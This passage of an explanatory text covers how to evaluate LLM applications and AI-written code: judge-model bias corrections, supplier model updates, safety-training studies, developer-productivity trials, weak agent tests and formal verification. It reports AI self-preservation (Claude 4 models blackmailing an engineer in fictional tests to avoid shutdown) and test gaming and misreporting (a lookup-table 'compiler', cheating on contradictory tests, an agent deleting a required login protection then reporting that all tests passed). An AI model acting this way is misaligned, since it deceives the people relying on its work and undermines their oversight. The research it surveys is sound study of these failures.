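Lianmin Zheng and colleagues provided much of the early support for using language models to judge model outputs in 2023. GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of the comparisons where both named a winner, while people agreed with each other in 81%. The study also found biases. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers. Some judge models nearly always preferred an answer padded with repeated points, though GPT-4 mostly did not. There were also signs that models favoured their own answers, but too little data to be sure. A team can reduce the order bias by asking for a verdict in both orders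 and counting a win only if the two agree.

Even a judge that usually agrees with people can give a misleading total, because its two kinds of error rarely cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that medical statisticians have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The share it passes overall is

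p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 98% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so that q₀ is 0.70. If it passes 85% of the assistant's answers, the true share of good ones is 0.55/0.68, or about 81%. The judge's pass rate overstates the share of good answers whenever that share is below about 94%. It also understates improvements, since a ten-point rise in the share of good answers raises the pass rate by only 6.8 points.

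To estimate q₀ and q₁, people have to grade a calibration set of answers that the judge has also graded, and this adds uncertainty. With 1,000 test answers, a calculation that treats the judge as perfect gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 87%, which excludes the corrected figure of 81%. Lee and colleagues' method, with 100 good and 100 bad answers in the calibration set, gives 76% to 87%. Having the judge grade a million more test answers would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimates of q₀ and q₁.

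If people have to grade answers anyway, a team could skip the judge and estimate quality from the human grades alone. The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that, with large samples and an unlimited supply of judged answers, adding the judge described above improves the estimate only as much as grading about 28% more answers by hand. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. None of the judges improved on an estimate made directly from the same number of human grades. GPT-4.1-mini did improve on it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

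A judge saves much more labour if the team calibrates it once and reuses it for every new prompt. The correction stays valid when the share of good answers changes, but only if the judge passes the same proportion of good answers, and of bad ones, as before. Suppose two prompts both produce 80% good answers, but the second prompt's answers are longer, and the judge passes 45% of its bad answers, compared with 30% for the first. The raw scores are 84.4% and 87.4%. Correcting both with the first prompt's error rates gives 80.0% and 84.4%, which widens the gap from 3.0 to 4.4 percentage points even though the prompts are equally good.

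*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this kind of comparison. It recommends reporting whether products share a calibration set and giving J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each. In the example, J is 0.68 for the first prompt and 0.53 for the second, a difference large enough to make a shared calibration hard to defend. When two versions are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can make the worse one score higher.

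All these methods treat the human grades as correct. The six people who graded the same 50 replies marked between 0 and 20 of them as tactless, so q₀ and q₁ for the same judge would have been quite different depending on whose grades were used. The factory's team would have to agree on written grading rules, and measure how well its graders agree, before precise values of q₀ and q₁ meant much.

### When the supplier changes the model

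Suppliers often sell access both to fixed versions of a model and to a general name that points to the newest version. An application that uses the general name can start behaving differently when the supplier releases a new version, even though nobody has edited the application. Choosing a fixed version only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions.

A new version can cause negative flips even if average quality rises. A prompt is also partly fitted to one model's behavior. If the developers repeated the restart rule three times because the old model often failed to follow it, the new model may refuse to discuss restarts at all. The team therefore has to treat the prompt and model version as a pair and rerun every case on the new pair before switching. It can't test only the parts that changed, because the supplier rarely says what changed.

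The team needs more than the prompt and the version to reproduce an old result. De Martino and colleagues note that a published result can be impossible to repeat if details such as the conversation history, the temperature, the retrieved documents or any hidden use of tools are missing.

Updates to the judge are easier to overlook. Suppose the supplier improves the judge in the earlier example so that it passes 15% of bad answers instead of 30%. The assistant is unchanged and 81% of its answers are still good, but its raw score falls from 85% to 82%. A developer who saw only the score might look for a fault in the prompt. Rerunning the judge on the calibration set would reveal the cause, if the team had kept the human grades.

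### When behaviour is tuned to the tests

Every round of evaluation-driven development fits the prompt a little more closely to the collected cases. Suppose the developers try 20 prompts on 100 cases, and each prompt's true rate of good answers is 80%. If the prompts' scores vary independently, the best one will typically score about 87%. The developers would choose it and expect an improvement that doesn't exist. As with a trained model, the final check needs cases that weren't used to make the choice.

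Suppliers have the same problem on a larger scale when they train models to behave safely. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to correct this, using scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it was tempted to do 22% of the time.

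Training the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. In that respect the training made matters worse, because it removed a warning sign but left most of the underlying problem.

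In another dataset, which contained no such temptations, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them careful advice. This dataset had only 3 million tokens, but it reduced misbehaviour on the test about as much as the largest set of scenarios, which had 85 million. The resulting model also did best on the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, helped too. In another experiment, training on these documents together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

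The effect depended on the last step in making the advice dataset as well as on the choice of subject. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without it, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%, so a supplier that trained on ethical advice without this step might gain very little. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with smaller or older Claude models, measured the results with Anthropic's own audits, and acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

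*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that good examples leave much of what a model learns undetermined. The researchers first trained models on documents that described different sets of values, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could then adopt different values. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, except that here the researchers chose what caused the models to differ.

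By December 2026, Anthropic's own researchers were still cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judged that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which showed only that some training carries over better than the rest. Lindsey's judgement is broad and not based on a measurement, but it comes from people who investigate Claude's failures and whose employer would prefer a more favourable conclusion.

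A supplier's high score on a well-known safety test is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant will treat an impatient operator on a night shift at the factory. The team needs test cases from its own machines that no supplier has trained on. The model's written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to about why it passed a case. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

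## Programs written through dialogue with a generative model

The factory's assistant runs a generative model for every answer. If the developers instead ask a model to write a program, such as the temperature check, they need the model only until the program is finished. The program is ordinary source code, perhaps a single line that reports a fault for any reading above 90°C, and it does not change if the supplier later replaces the model. An engineer can read that line, a tester can try it on both sides of the threshold, and a verifier can prove it correct for every reading.

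Later changes are also easier to follow than in a neural network, where retraining can alter every weight. An edit to the code may still break something elsewhere, but version control shows every line that changed. Programs written through dialogue therefore keep most of the advantages of hand-written code, provided someone uses them.

### The loop and its variants

A person makes a request, the model writes code, and someone runs it. The outcome, such as an error message or a complaint, becomes part of the next request. Variants of this loop differ mainly in who checks the code and what they check it against.

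In vibe coding, the person judges the program by using it and largely stops reading the code. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes vibe coding as valuable for prototypes and learning, but questions whether it can support large business systems. JST CRDS adds that vibe coding lets people with no software development training build systems, which increases concern about quality.

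Specification-driven development starts with written requirements and tests. One version, Shift-Up, comes from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland and returns to the V-model. People handle the top of the V (requirements, architecture and acceptance tests), while models do most of the detailed design, coding and low-level testing. *Towards Shift-Up* (Stirbu, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) assigns people work in every phase except coding. Five interns tried an early form of the method for ten person-months in total, and one lesson was that models tend to miss failures in their own output.

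Lipsanen, Kalliokoski and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Up*, then used a fuller version to build a web application for an online snack bar:

1. The developer interviewed the customer, and a model helped to draw out the requirements.
2. The model wrote a requirements document and revised it three times, looking for vague or contradictory terms.
3. It divided the requirements into 68 short user stories and turned these into 175 acceptance tests that a computer could run.
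4. A second model divided the work into ten phases, each with tests to pass.
5. The second model wrote the code phase by phase. When a test failed, it received the output and tried again.

Another developer built the same application by prompting a model without this preparation. In that project, 52% of the prompts dealt with problems the developer had found by hand, compared with 9% in the Shift-Up project, where most prompts told the agent to continue. A lower share of such prompts doesn't prove that the program is better, and the researchers had not yet evaluated the code or finished the Shift-Up version. Only one developer used each method, and the Shift-Up developer started with a more thorough interview.

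An autonomous agent repeatedly edits files and runs tests on its own until it determines that the work is complete. Amalfitano, Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products*, call such an agent a "teammate", as opposed to a "copilot", which acts only when a developer prompts it. With an autonomous agent, the developer has fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding, so the checks at the end matter more.

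### Human review

According to *AfterVibe* (2026), nobody fully understands the code after a vibe coding session, including the person who asked for it. The paper proposes using the conversation and the code changes to recover a written specification that a reviewer could compare with the code. In its tests, the recovered specifications were essentially sufficient to reconstruct the code. This suggests they describe the code well, including any mistakes in it, but it doesn't show that the code does what the person wanted.

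Experienced reviewers often reject code that passes its tests. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by models. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which automated tests decide whether a patch works. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the model-written patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness (they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted). Some rejected patches merely had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the issue. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model could revise its patch after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do.

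Reviewing generated code also takes time, which can cancel the time saved in writing it. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent part of their time checking code they then discarded.

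METR (2026) began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the true saving was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. In a progress report, METR concluded that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

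Surveys are a poor substitute for trials. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first trial had found a slowdown at around the earlier date. METR staff, who knew that people's beliefs about the effect of AI had differed from measurements, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Review also misses some problems. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes after projects had accepted them. The odds that one of these changes later needed a fix were 1.62 times the odds for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. At acceptance, the changes that later needed fixes looked nearly the same as the others. About 70% of the fixes came from the same agent that had made the change. These averages may hide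 large differences between agents, since *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

### Tests that share the code's mistakes

Suppose the factory wants a fault reported only above 90°C, but a developer writes, "Report a fault when the temperature reaches 90°C." The model reasonably interprets "reaches" as including 90.0, so it writes "at or above" in the code and adds a test that expects a fault at exactly 90.0. The test always passes because the same misreading produced both the test and the code.

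Asking a second model for the tests may not help, since it would probably interpret the sentence the same way. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Shift-Up has this weakness too, because the model that wrote the acceptance tests and the model that wrote the code both relied on the same requirements document. To catch the mistake, the factory needs a case from outside the request, such as an engineer's note that 90.0 is normal.

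Many tests written by agents check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had a weak explicit check of the result or none. A test with no explicit check runs the temperature program and passes unless it crashes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow code and found that most of the accepted tests also passed on the code before the fix, so they were no evidence that the fix had worked. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that changes made with agents' help were less likely than human ones to update or delete existing tests, so old tests need attention as well.

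### Long chains of requests

Small errors matter more when nobody checks the work between requests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had produced for the previous one. Hidden tests graded the code after every request, but the agent never received the results. The table shows five of the ten models.

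| Model | Everything works after request 20 | No mistake at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% |

On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains. Much of that drop is expected because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success at each step would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, and the agents averaged about 40%.

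More worryingly, the agents seldom found their earlier mistakes, and a request that started from broken code failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the developers' code. When the earlier agent-written code was correct, building on it was almost as safe as building on human code. Models were also poor reviewers, giving the right answer 53% of the time when asked whether a finished implementation was correct.

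When the researchers told agents only that verification had failed and allowed them one repair, the completion rate for chains rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also increased the share of chains with a step that broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

### Passing tests without doing the task

An agent that can see the tests may fit its code to them instead of to the request. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements.

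In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The finished program looked up each test program in the table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

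Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The paper counts both cases as "reward hacking", but the database program resembles the work of a team that ran its unit tests and skipped integration testing. Adding tests that combine features to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. The main models, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the best ones in the table above.

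*ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered tests to contradict the task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of one set of tasks. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a rate of 81% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tasks. In one of its examples, an agent made a faulty test pass by deleting a protection against hijacked logins that the task required it to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

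SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before an agent starts work. One run of a model translates the task description into the formal language Lean without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1% of the contradictory tasks, while a model asked to judge the tasks directly cleared 39.8%. But SpecGuard reached no verdict on another 34.9%, so it detected 57.0% of the contradictions, slightly fewer than the 60.2% found by the other method. Its advantages are fewer false clearances and, often, a proof that others can check.

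Even professionally assembled tests contain many errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the task description, and others accept incomplete work. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

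### Security flaws

Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users need but rarely check what an attacker could make it do. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 programming tasks with a known security risk. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) gave agents about 200 feature requests from real projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of the solutions worked, but only 10.5% both worked and were secure, so about five in six working solutions had a security flaw that the functional tests missed. These results are hard to compare with human performance because the researchers chose requests on which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability. Neither study gives a rate for ordinary code, and both used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Both show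 that programs need a separate security check, because they can pass every functional test and still be easy to attack.

### Comparison with a reference program

When an older program already does the job, it can serve as the test oracle. In 2026, hobbyists used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that had taken volunteer teams years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a site for this hobby, announced in October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the task suits agents because software can automatically check the result against the original.

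In the strictest form of this work, an agent writes source code for one function of the game and compiles it with the compiler the studio used. A program then compares its machine instructions with those in the game. If they are identical, the new function behaves like the old one on every input, and nobody has to write a specification or tests. A lookup table like the one in the compiler task would fail this comparison. A match also preserves every bug in the original, and it does not ensure that a person can understand the new source code.

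A company that moves an old payroll program to a new language can also use the old program as a reference. The machine instructions will differ, so the company has to run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. This is called differential testing, and it can miss a rare case that is absent from the inputs. It still avoids much of the difficulty that De Millo and colleagues saw in the French railway's 3,000 pay rates, because nobody has to write all the rates down again. A new feature, however, has no old program to compare with.

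### Proving generated code correct

A proof can cover every input without a reference program, but it needs a formal specification. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The developer has to add that the output holds the same items as the input. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the whole specification is:

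```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The first "ensures" line requires the output to be in order, and the second requires it to contain the same items as the input. The second line compares multisets, which count repeats. If it compared plain sets, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and still pass. Even the full specification permits a sorting method that takes hours on a long list.

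With the specification settled, a model can produce verified code in a loop:

1. It writes the program, along with hints for the proof. For a loop that sorts one item at a time, a hint might be that the items handled so far are in order and that none has been lost.
2. The verifier turns the program and the specification into logical formulas and tries to prove them.
3. If the proof fails, the model receives the error message and revises the program or the hints.
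4. If the proof succeeds, the program meets the specification on every input.

The number of wrong attempts the model makes doesn't matter, provided the verifier is sound and the model cannot alter the specification or insert unproved assumptions. A proof obtained this way gives much better assurance than proofs about network weights could, because it covers a readable program with a stated purpose.

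The success rates Tegmark reported match those in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues, who gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs.

| Language | Specifications | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, which verifies programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of it. The three sets of tasks also differ, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the languages. All the results date from September 2025, and the Lean figure in particular is weak evidence of what models can do now.

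### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read it, without checking anything. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

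Such speed is possible because people don't have to follow the argument. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which are the same whether Claude or a mathematician wrote the step. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, that its definitions are right, and that the proof adds no assumptions. The theorem here is short. It states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

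Five days later, a shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. A shorter proof is no more certain, but it is more useful to someone who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true.

### How far this extends to everyday software

Optimists such as Tegmark think the same division of labour could work for programs, with people reading only a short specification. The Riemann proof removes one of the main objections, that models cannot write long enough proofs. It also weakens De Millo and colleagues' argument that proofs need a community of readers to be believed, because mathematicians have good reason to accept the result even though few people can have read all 17 million lines.

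Sceptics can point out that software requirements are harder to settle than the statement of a theorem. Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof, whereas a customer can change a program's requirements during development. The snack bar's requirements filled 68 user stories before anyone wrote code, and some of what its owner wants, such as an inviting page, has no formal definition.

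Models can also draft specifications, but somebody has to check the drafts. When Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 of SpecGuard's proofs by hand, 52 were based on faithful translations of the task and its tests. The other eight were valid Lean proofs of statements that had been translated wrongly. These tasks were also relatively easy to formalise, because the method covers only behaviour that can be expressed as input and output values, which excludes programs that run several processes at once.

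*VibeContract* (2026) proposes that AI should write such specifications, called contracts, and that developers should check them lightly. A light check could easily overlook the missing line in the sorting example. As a precaution, the developer can ask a model for the simplest program that meets the contract. If that program returns an empty list, the developer will see what the contract is missing.

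Verification is most practical where a requirement is short and stable. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) starts with safety-critical software, where the risk of failure can justify the extra work, and passes generated programs through a chain of models and formal checks. Much ordinary software also has parts worth verifying. In the snack bar's application, a developer could state and prove that the amount charged equals the sum of the items ordered, or that customers see only their own orders. Proving the second property would rule out a serious security flaw that functional tests might miss. The factory rule that locks the restart button above 90°C takes one line to specify.
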